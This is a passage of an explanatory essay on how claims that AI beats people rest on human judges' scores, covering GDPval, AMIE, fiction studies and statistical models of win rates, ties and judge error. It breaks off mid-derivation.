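# Claims that AI outperforms people when human judges do the scoring

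## What is the difference between winning by measurement and winning by judges' scores?

Claims that artificial intelligence (AI) outperforms people are based on either measurement or opinion. In the first case, an AI system won a game or produced a proof that a computer then checked. In the second, people compared the AI's work with human work and preferred the AI's.

Sport has long had the same division. A sprinter wins a 100-metre race with the fastest time, and a chess player wins by checkmate. A figure skater wins on marks from a panel of judges, the people who score or rank a performance or a piece of work. You can tell the two kinds of contest apart by imagining different people watching. The same sprinter would win in front of different spectators, but a different panel might give the skating gold medal to someone else, and it could be hard to say which panel was right.

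AI achievements divide the same way. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of its moves. A more extreme case came in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out. Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved it in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the one before. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted the proof and that nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had come across. A panel marking the proof for clarity would presumably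 score it near zero, but that wouldn't affect its validity. The same is true of the Lean-checked proofs, covered in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that Anthropic and OpenAI used to settle a 1979 conjecture about computational complexity within hours of each other.

Measurement still requires some human judgment, but only on narrow questions that a second person can recheck. Someone had to mark out the 100 metres, and someone has to confirm that a formal proof proves the right theorem. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released formally stated a different theorem from the one the accompanying paper claimed. The Riemann proof avoids this problem by using a definition of the hypothesis that other people had already written and reviewed. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself examined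 another of Anthropic's results, a counterexample in the theory of infinite-dimensional spaces. It ran the proof through three separate checkers, then unpacked every definition to confirm that the statement matched the original problem.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, had professionals rank unlabelled pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, some by AI models and some by human experts. A report that comes first has won because those professionals preferred it. This is a judged comparison, meaning a test that compares AI work and human work through judges' scores or preferences. It lacks an outside criterion, which is a measure of success that does not depend on the judges' opinion, such as a later outcome or a checked answer.

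### Four things "superhuman" can mean

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) asks which tasks a "superintelligence" is "super" at, and compared with which humans. A comparison scored by judges raises both questions and a couple more.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a court would enforce the non-compete clause in a departing engineer's contract. An AI system and several lawyers each write a legal memo on the question, using the same facts. A panel of senior lawyers reads the unsigned memos in pairs and picks the better one in each pair. The AI's memo usually wins, and somebody calls the system superhuman.

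"Outperforms" might mean that the judges preferred the AI's memo to those of *the people sampled*, which is all the panel has directly shown. If the lawyers were second-year associates with two hours to spare, the result covers only lawyers in that position. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that "human-level" claims shift with the benchmark and with the sample of people, who are often whoever was easy to get, such as graduate students or collaborators. The choice of task matters as much, since a win on non-compete clauses is little evidence of how the AI would do on maritime insurance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim picks the set.

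Or it might mean that the judges preferred the AI's memo to the work of *the best people*, say the country's leading employment litigators, with as much time as they wanted. Chess had this kind of test when Deep Blue played Kasparov. It is harder to arrange for judged comparisons because leading professionals are busy and expensive. Genewein and colleagues set a still higher standard for superintelligence. Their standard is a system that beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so on virtually every task, which is far more than a panel comparing pairs of memos can test.

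A third possibility is that the AI does better on *an outside criterion*, such as how often its memos correctly predict the court's ruling, which doesn't depend on the panel's taste. Suppose that in 100 disputes the panel prefers the AI's memo 70 times, but the AI predicts the ruling correctly 60 times and the lawyers 65 times. The AI writes the memos that senior lawyers like better, but a client who cares about the ruling should still choose the human lawyers. The ruling is an imperfect measure too, because many disputes settle, and a good memo also warns the client about risks and suggests a better clause for next time.

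The last meaning is that the AI may be better in ways the judges cannot see. Suppose its memo rests on an argument that nobody on the panel follows, but that an appeal court adopts five years later. The panel will probably take the argument for a mistake or score the memo the same as any competent one, even though the AI's memo was better. By definition, the panel's scores cannot be evidence for this kind of superiority, and anyone defending a low-scoring system could claim it. The proof has to come from another source, as it did from Lean for an argument about prime numbers that no human understands.

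Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined natural language understanding (NLU) benchmarks on which AI systems had overtaken the human baseline, the score set by particular people working under particular conditions. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat that baseline on six, but the comparison was uneven. The systems took the full test, while on one task people had answered only 100 questions, about 3% of it. Workers on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some of the official answers were also wrong or absurd. One item asked what changes the motion of a moving object, and the key accepted "Mass of the object" but rejected "The object's mass". A trained system can learn the quirks of a key like that, which would cause a sensible person to lose points.

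Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the claims of superhuman performance lacked adequate grounds, but said they had no evidence that people were still better either. The paper's verdict on AI is now out of date, since it dealt with specialised systems of the early 2020s and excluded ChatGPT because its scores on these tests were too low to matter. Its account of how opinion gets into a test that looks like pure measurement has held up better. A program scored these benchmarks, but people had written the answers. On the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, the human score came from comparing one worker's answer with those of other workers, so a human "error" could simply mean that two people had picked slightly different phrases.

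### Agreeing and being right

Measurement theory distinguishes between reliability and validity. Reliability is how far judges agree with one another, and with themselves on a second look. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality the testers want to measure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, and notes that "success" on a task can combine several qualities, such as whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the rules. A single score may track one of these qualities much better than another.

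Reliability can be poor even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to mental-health questions. The study measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. For a single rater, it was below 0.40 on every factor, and only 0.087 on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Averaging all three raters' scores raised the figures only to between 0.223 and 0.556. The experts held different clinical views about what an AI should do, so the low agreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness.

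High reliability is more reassuring than it should be. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, notes that measures can be reliable without being valid. In the memo example, three senior lawyers might all prefer memo A to memo B, then choose the same way when they reread both a week later. Their choices are perfectly reliable but wrong, because memo A relies on a precedent that a higher court overturned last month. None of the three has heard about the ruling, which memo B mentions.

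Research on sports judges has trouble seeing this kind of error too. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, wanted to know how accurate judges are in eight sports, including diving, gymnastics and figure skating. For that they needed the true quality of each performance, which nobody has on file. They used the panel's median mark instead. If *s* is one judge's mark and *c* is the median, the judge's error is

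*e* = *s* − *c*

They then divide each error by the typical spread of marks for performances of that standard, and combine the results into a score for the judge, where zero is perfect. Suppose four judges out of five give a dive 8.0, and the fifth, the only one to notice a fault, gives it 6.5. The median is 8.0, so the four judges have an error of zero and the one who noticed the fault has an error of −1.5.

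Heiniger and Mercier acknowledge that a judge who is rated poorly on a single performance may only be "out of consensus", and that video analysis after the event gives a better reference mark in sports such as gymnastics. Over thousands of performances, the median is probably a decent guide, as long as the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If most of a panel makes the same mistake, their judging will look excellent under this method.

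Checking validity therefore requires evidence other than agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual kinds, which apply readily to the memos. The marking sheet should cover everything a memo is for, not only the parts that are easy to mark. The marks should rise and fall with an external criterion, such as court rulings. They should also match other respectable measures of legal skill and be unrelated to things that shouldn't count, such as length. That last check matters particularly for AI, because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or wordiness.

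### How a judged sport works, and how far it resembles an AI evaluation

In figure skating, according to the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's world federation, a technical panel of three officials identifies each jump, spin or step sequence during the performance and decides its level of difficulty where the rules call for one. A published chart gives each element a base value. Up to nine judges then mark how well the skater performed it, from −5 to +5. The highest and lowest marks are dropped and the rest are averaged to give a trimmed mean, which raises or lowers the base value. If the marks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the 1 and the 4 are dropped, and the other seven average about 2.7. The judges also mark the whole programme for composition, presentation and skating skills, and a fall leads to a deduction. Counting the rotations in a jump is close to measurement, but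 the execution marks are the opinions of well-trained judges, and a group of experts sets the base values.

AI evaluations with human judges and judged sports both rely on experts, often working from written criteria, and their results can have large consequences. Singapore promises a million dollars to an individual Olympic champion, and a finding that AI has overtaken lawyers could affect who gets hired. Sport also has a long public record of the same judges at work, which AI evaluation mostly doesn't have yet. Heiniger and Mercier had more than 228,000 marks from figure skating alone.

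But skating judges work under different conditions from the experts in GDPval. Skating judges watch live, with video replay for certain elements, and know whose performance they are marking. The GDPval experts spent over an hour on the average comparison and saw files without names, although Patwardhan and colleagues concede that a model's style may have revealed which work was its own. A skating judge is also supposed to mark each skater against the code rather than against other skaters, while many AI evaluations use pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two pieces of work on the same task and says which is better or that they tie.

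Judges' scores also differ in whether later events can show them to be wrong. Skating judges can misapply the code, but a programme has no use after the performance, so nothing that happens later will show that the silver medallist's programme worked better than the winner's. A client acts on a legal memo, and a court may eventually rule on the matter, which could show that the judges preferred the worse memo.

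## Which claims that AI outperforms people rest on judges' scores?

The best-known judged comparison between AI and working professionals is probably GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that could be done mostly on a computer. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, film editors, private detectives and concierges.

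### How GDPval works

People who do these jobs wrote the tasks. They averaged 14 years of experience, and fewer than one in ten applicants was accepted. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished work (the "deliverable"), which serves as the human baseline.

On a conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues give the example of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii who has to write up the procedure for booking members' lodging. Two supplied documents contain the steps and the screenshots. The result must be a professionally branded PDF that colleagues can follow easily on paper or on screen. A program could check that no step is missing, but somebody has to judge whether the branding looks professional.

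The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI has released 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the paper's main results come from those. Experts reported that each of these takes a person 404 minutes on average, or nearly seven hours.

A judge from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables by how well they fulfil the request and writes down the reasons. Each model attempted each task three times, and three judges compared each attempt with the expert's work, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour.

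Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how often the judges agreed. They gave a judgment the value 1 if the judge preferred the model's work, 0 if the judge preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two judges with values *H*₁ and *H*₂,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A pair of judges gets an agreement score of 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. The average was 70.8%.

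Agreement of 70.8% is lower than it may sound, because two judges who flipped coins and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time. If three judges looked at each piece of work and never called a tie, an average of 70.8% would mean that they were unanimous on about 56% of the work and split two to one on the rest. Agreement is 100% when all three judges agree and 33% when they split, because only one of the three pairs of judges then matches.

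Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work the judges could easily tell apart from an expert's, and lower for the strong models, which are the ones people make claims about. In a separate check, the researchers showed other experts work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert judged the model's work better.

This means that "experts preferred the AI's report" often describes a majority opinion with a dissenter. It doesn't mean that the judges were biased towards AI. If a judge sometimes picks the wrong winner at random, every model's result moves towards 50%, which raises a weak model's score and lowers a strong one's.

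### From 47.6% to 84.9%

The first results came out in September 2025. Judges rated work by the best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. They preferred the expert's work in the other 52.4%.

The first version of the paper nevertheless stated that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half" of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues corrected this to "just under half" in a later version. Their abstract described the best models as "approaching" industry experts, but Axios reported the result less carefully, under the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

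Results also varied widely between jobs. The strongest models came close to matching people in government, retail and wholesale work, while in some other sectors every model did badly. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

The figures then rose quickly. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported a wins-or-ties rate of 70.9%, which it said came from expert human judges, and called the model the first to perform at or above a human expert's level. The poster, for a 2026 conference, reports roughly 74% for the top model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for its predecessor GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI presents as more capable for difficult work, scored 82.3%, slightly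 below GPT-5.5. I would not read much into gaps of two or three points.

OpenAI did not say in April who did the judging, which matters because Patwardhan and colleagues also built a cheaper alternative to human experts, an LLM judge (a language model that scores work in place of a person). It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with one another. The judge was a version of GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less when scoring the stronger OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers, and they still recommend human judges. If people did the judging for the 84.9%, that figure is comparable with the 47.6%. If an LLM judge did, some of the rise could come from the change of judge.

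OpenAI's announcements of its next two flagship models don't give a wins-or-ties rate. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, instead gives results on GDPval-AA v2, a variant from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version of GDPval-AA used an LLM judge. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, has 1,747.8 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,493.7. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means a judge would prefer Sol's work about 81% of the time.

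But that is a comparison between two AI models. The published ratings include no human professional, so they cannot show whether Sol does better than one. A reader who saw the 84.9% in April might therefore mistake the higher Elo rating in July for a larger lead over people.

### What the GDPval tasks leave out

Each GDPval task includes everything the worker needs to know, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask the client a question or revise a draft after feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is. Judges rated 89% of the released tasks as well specified.

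The researchers tested how much detailed requests help the AI by cutting them to 42% of their original length, on average. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on them, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its results can't be compared directly with the main ones, and GPT-5 is now an old model. The experiment also didn't measure how much worse human experts would have done with the same short requests.

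The test also excludes manual work and any task that depends on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten know-how or conversations with other people. It includes a lawyer's memo, for example, but not the phone call in which the lawyer learns what the client is really worried about.

### Medical consultations with AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language model that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses entirely through conversation. Tao Tu and colleagues reported the main comparison with doctors in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Nature, 2025). They based the format on a standard examination for medical students, in which actors play patients and examiners mark the consultation.

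The study used 159 invented cases from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each case, a trained actor consulted AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors in separate text chats, without knowing which was which. The actors then rated the consultations from the patient's perspective. Specialist physicians, who also did not know which consultations were AMIE's, rated the clinical quality.

These judges rated many separate qualities, such as how well the doctor or AI took the patient's history and whether it showed empathy, while GDPval's judges only chose a winner. AMIE scored higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 criteria and on 25 of the actors' 26. It also diagnosed the cases more accurately. That result is closer to an outside criterion, because every case came with a correct diagnosis.

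The conditions may have favored AMIE. Primary care doctors normally see and examine their patients, and few have much practice diagnosing strangers by typing, whereas a language model communicates only in text. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for caution. Their result supports the claim that, in these judges' opinion, AMIE gave actors better text consultations than these 20 doctors did, but showing that AMIE is a better doctor would require other evidence.

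A 2026 feasibility study at an American academic medical centre tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors. A hundred adults chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment while a human supervisor watched, and no supervisor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Eight weeks later, researchers checked the medical records and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases.

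Judges who did not know the source of each plan also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's large lead in the simulated consultations did not reappear, although the two studies are hard to compare. The clinic's doctors met their patients in person and could use AMIE's output to prepare. The clinic study was also small, and its main purpose was to find out whether AMIE could work safely there.

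### Fiction, where experts and ordinary readers disagreed

The specialists and the actors in the AMIE study mostly agreed that AMIE was better. Expert readers disagreed with lay readers in a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers with graduate training in creative writing, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers then compared pairs of passages, without knowing who had written them, on writing quality and closeness to the author's style.

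At first the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt. The experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the humans. The lay readers' preferences were mixed.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI's writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style, and the lay readers also shifted toward it. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the AI losing habits, such as using clichés, that had counted against its earlier attempts.

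The study is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can beat trained writers at short imitations of a famous author. It did not compare the model with the famous author, or test whether the model or the writers could sustain a plot over 300 pages. It also shows the risk of generalising from one way of using a model, because the experts preferred human fiction when the model was used one way and AI fiction when it was used another.

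### The "AGI era"

OpenAI made a much broader claim when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026) points out in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

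It is less clear how far OpenAI itself claimed that AGI had arrived. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Franzen, however, attributes to the company the view that Astra likely marks the arrival of AGI. NDTV notes that OpenAI's official documents on Astra do not formally declare that AGI has arrived.

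The evidence at the launch consisted mainly of measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, when the best previous bound was 240. These results are impressive and don't depend on judges' taste, but they cover a small part of what people are paid to do.

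ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Astra scored 99.9%, against 48% for the average human tester, according to TechRepublic. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But the 99.9% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's system. With the foundation's standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% (EconoTimes, 2026). Both scores are above the human average, but skill at puzzles is only indirect evidence of how well a system would do paid work.

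The launch results included no human baseline for the tests closest to paid work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those scores beat earlier models, but we can't tell from them whether a competent professional would have scored 30% or 95%. OpenAI also quoted satisfied customers, including Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who compared Astra's approach to that of a discerning lawyer. His opinion is informed, but it didn't come from a blind comparison of work by Astra and by lawyers.

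OpenAI's published results for Astra did not include GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. TechRepublic called the omission odd given the definition of AGI, and EconoTimes reported in late October that OpenAI had still not published a GDPval result for the model. The omission may be innocent, since earlier models already won or tied more than four out of five comparisons, leaving little room to show progress, and human judging takes thousands of hours.

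Even a very high GDPval score would have covered only part of the definition. The tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations, which leaves out work such as bedside nursing and roof repair. Completing a fully specified task in one attempt also doesn't show that a system is "highly autonomous". The AGI claim may still be right, since Astra can do many things that GDPval never tested. But the launch evidence did not include the direct comparison between Astra and professionals across a broad range of jobs that the definition requires.

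### The judged comparisons side by side

| Case | Judges | Human baseline | Blinding | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, September 2025 | Professionals in the same occupation | An expert's deliverable for each task | No names, but style could give the model away | Ranking, counted as win, tie or loss |
| GDPval, April 2026 | Not stated | Industry professionals' work | Not stated | Wins-or-ties rate |
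| AMIE, simulated consultations | Specialist physicians and patient-actors | 20 primary care doctors using text chat | Yes | Ratings on 32 and 26 criteria |
| AMIE, real patients | Clinical assessors | The clinic's own doctors | Yes | Ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans |
| Fiction, 2025 | Expert and lay readers | Trained writers imitating famous authors | Yes | Pairwise comparison |

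## Which people did the AI beat, and what does a win rate say about the margin?

Each GDPval task has one human deliverable, so "AI beats lawyers" means that the AI beat one particular lawyer on each task it won, working with a given amount of time, tools and incentives. Another lawyer, or the same one with an extra week, might have won.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, put the same questions about pictures to people and to 20 AI models. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. The answers were scored against a key, so the conditions people work under can change which models beat them even without human judges.

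Published reports rarely give such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took the test. Only one stated a time limit. The human studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell from the reports.

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement theory to write recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines for AI evaluations in general. They turned these into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance.

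Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, testers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Testers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests.

For the memo on the non-compete clause, a reader would need to know whether the lawyers specialise in employment law, whether they could search a legal database and whether they could use AI themselves. Pay matters too, since a lawyer on a flat fee of $50 has little reason to check every precedent. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), in which researchers carried out projects that people or AI had proposed, reports such conditions in unusual detail. The researchers had three months, earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, and could publish the results. Those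 who worked on human ideas spent 113 hours on average. Readers can use these figures to judge whether the pay was enough to get an experienced researcher's best work.

GDPval's experts were well qualified. They needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues describe them as well compensated. The experts estimated that their tasks took nearly seven hours on average to complete. Other professionals checked these estimates, but the figure is still less certain than the experts' qualifications.

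*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, has the most demanding human baseline among these studies. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant field and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on it first. The people and the models had the same computing budget and the same AI assistant to write their code, but the people could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, and only the best attempt counted. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat this baseline. The people needed about 2.3 times as much computing time to reach comparable results, although the 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The scores came from the measured results of the experiments.

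### Beating a typical expert and beating the best of ten

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in 1927 that helps to show what a win rate means. Each piece of work has a quality, *q*, which nobody can observe directly. The further apart two pieces are in quality, the more often judges pick the better one:

P(A beats B) = Φ((*q*_A − *q*_B) / *s*)

Here *s* measures how much the judges' impressions vary, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the two pieces are equally good, each wins half the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952 with a slightly different curve:

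P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q*_A − *q*_B))

Elo ratings use the same curve with different units.

Now apply this to the memos, and suppose for the moment that the judges never make a mistake. Expert memos have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The AI's memos average 1 and are more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between a random AI memo and a random expert memo averages 1, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The AI wins whenever the gap is above zero:

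P(AI beats a random expert) = Φ(1 / 1.12) ≈ 81%

Suppose instead that ten experts each write a memo on the question, and the AI has to beat the best one. An AI memo of quality 1 is better than 84% of expert memos, but the chance that it's better than all ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. Averaged over all the AI's memos, some better and some worse than this one, the chance is 24.5%, even though the same AI beats a typical expert four times out of five.

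The AI could also write ten memos. If somebody reliably picked its best one, that memo would beat the best of the ten experts' memos about 65% of the time, and ten AI memos cost much less than hiring ten lawyers.

Nor does the 81% tell you which kind of AI you have. An AI whose memos average 2, with a standard deviation of 2, would have the same win rate against a random expert:

| | Steady AI (average 1, standard deviation 0.5) | Erratic AI (average 2, standard deviation 2) |
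|---|---|---|
| Beats a random expert | 81% | 81% |
| Beats the best of ten experts | 24.5% | 59% |
| Produces work below −3 (experts: 0.1%) | Practically never | 0.6% |

The erratic AI is better if you want a brilliant memo and can throw away the bad ones, but you would probably prefer the steady one if you have to file whatever you get.

The results of real comparisons also depend heavily on which people the AI has to beat. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and AI models wrote the others. For each paper, a scientist picked the best and the worst human review, then said which AI reviews were at least as good as each. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the worst human review in 73.4% of these assessments and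 the best one in 48.6%.

The scientists also rated each criticism separately. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer. But GPT-5.2 could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine, so a human who added a few minor points could lower their percentage.

Research on creativity shows the same difference between average and best performance. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Conditions matter here too, as Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) found in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*.

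Those chatbots are now old, but *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), which reviews research up to June 2026, reports a similar pattern. In most independent comparisons, AI models beat the average person on this kind of task by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If people's ideas and AI ideas vary equally in quality, that corresponds to win rates of roughly 64% to 97%. In large samples, the most creative people still outscored the models.

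In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of people and teams of AI models proposed solutions to six practical problems, and judges rated the ideas without knowing their source. The top AI idea scored 58% higher than the top human idea, but a single best idea is an unreliable measure because the side that produces more ideas has more chances of a great one. Comparing the top 5% of each side's ideas avoids that problem, and the AI teams still won, 0.53 to 0.37.

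### Why 50% wins-or-ties is not parity

Suppose the AI wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%. Neither side is ahead, but the AI's wins-or-ties rate is 60%, and so is the human's. If *t* is the share of ties, the two sides are level when

wins-or-ties rate = 50% + *t*/2

If an AI wins or ties 50% of comparisons and ties 20%, it wins 30% and loses 50%, which is worse than parity.

Counting ties with wins matters most for results near 50%. GPT-5.5's reported 84.9% on GDPval means it lost 15.1% of comparisons, so it would only be level with the experts if nearly 70% were ties. According to the research group Epoch AI, GDPval's public leaderboard gives both the win rate and the wins-or-ties rate, so readers can subtract one from the other to find the share of ties. The peer-review figures of 73.4% and 48.6% also include ties, although the paper calls them "win rates". The best human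 review was therefore strictly better than GPT-5.2's in 51.4% of assessments.

One way to handle ties is to count each as half a win, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes. An AI with 40% wins, 40% losses and 20% ties then scores 50%, as it should. The paper also describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which judges call a tie whenever the quality gap is too small for them to notice.

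But ties may depend more on the task than on the competitors. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three collections of votes in which users compared two chatbots' answers. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings made almost no difference. If the same holds for AI and professionals, a developer could raise a competent model's wins-or-ties rate just by adding easy tasks, which both sides would do equally well.

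### How would a second expert do?

A second expert from the same pool, working under the same conditions, would win as often as she lost against the first. If 20% of comparisons were ties, she would win or tie 60% of the time.

In GDPval, the expert who supplied the deliverable also wrote the task, and presumably had a clear idea of what a good answer looked like. A second professional would read the request without that knowledge, as the AI does. Suppose she won 35% of comparisons with the expert's deliverable, tied 20% and lost 45%, for a wins-or-ties rate of 55%. An AI with the same tie rate and a wins-or-ties rate of 58% would be slightly behind the task's author and slightly ahead of the second professional. The headline GDPval results don't include a second expert, so we don't know whether writing the task gives an expert an advantage, or how large it is.

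Translation research comes closest to such a test. At WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, annotators mark errors in human translations as they do in the machine entries. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results. For English to German, the contest twice included two human translations of the same texts, which came first and third out of 16 entries in 2022, and sixth and ninth out of 19 in 2024. The system that finished second in 2022 beat one human translation and lost to the other, so a study that included only one of them could have concluded either that machines had overtaken people or that they had not. In 2024 the choice of human translation mattered less, because five systems finished ahead of both.

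### How judges' mistakes hide the margin

So far the judges have been perfect, and real judges aren't. Suppose that two judges choose between an AI memo and a human memo, with no ties allowed. Each judge picks the better memo with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

GDPval's experts agreed about 71% of the time. Putting 0.71 into the formula gives *a* ≈ 0.82, so each judge is right about 82% of the time.

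Now let *p* be the share of comparisons in which the AI's memo really is better. The AI wins when its memo is better and the judge notices, or when its memo is worse and the judge gets it wrong:

observed win rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

If the AI's memo is better every single time, *p* is 1 and the observed win rate is only 82%. The AI from the worked example, whose memos are better than a random expert's 81% of the time, would score about 70%. More judges won't help if the testers count each vote separately, because every extra vote has the same chance of being wrong. (A majority vote can help when mistakes are independent.)

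If you know *a*, you can work backwards:

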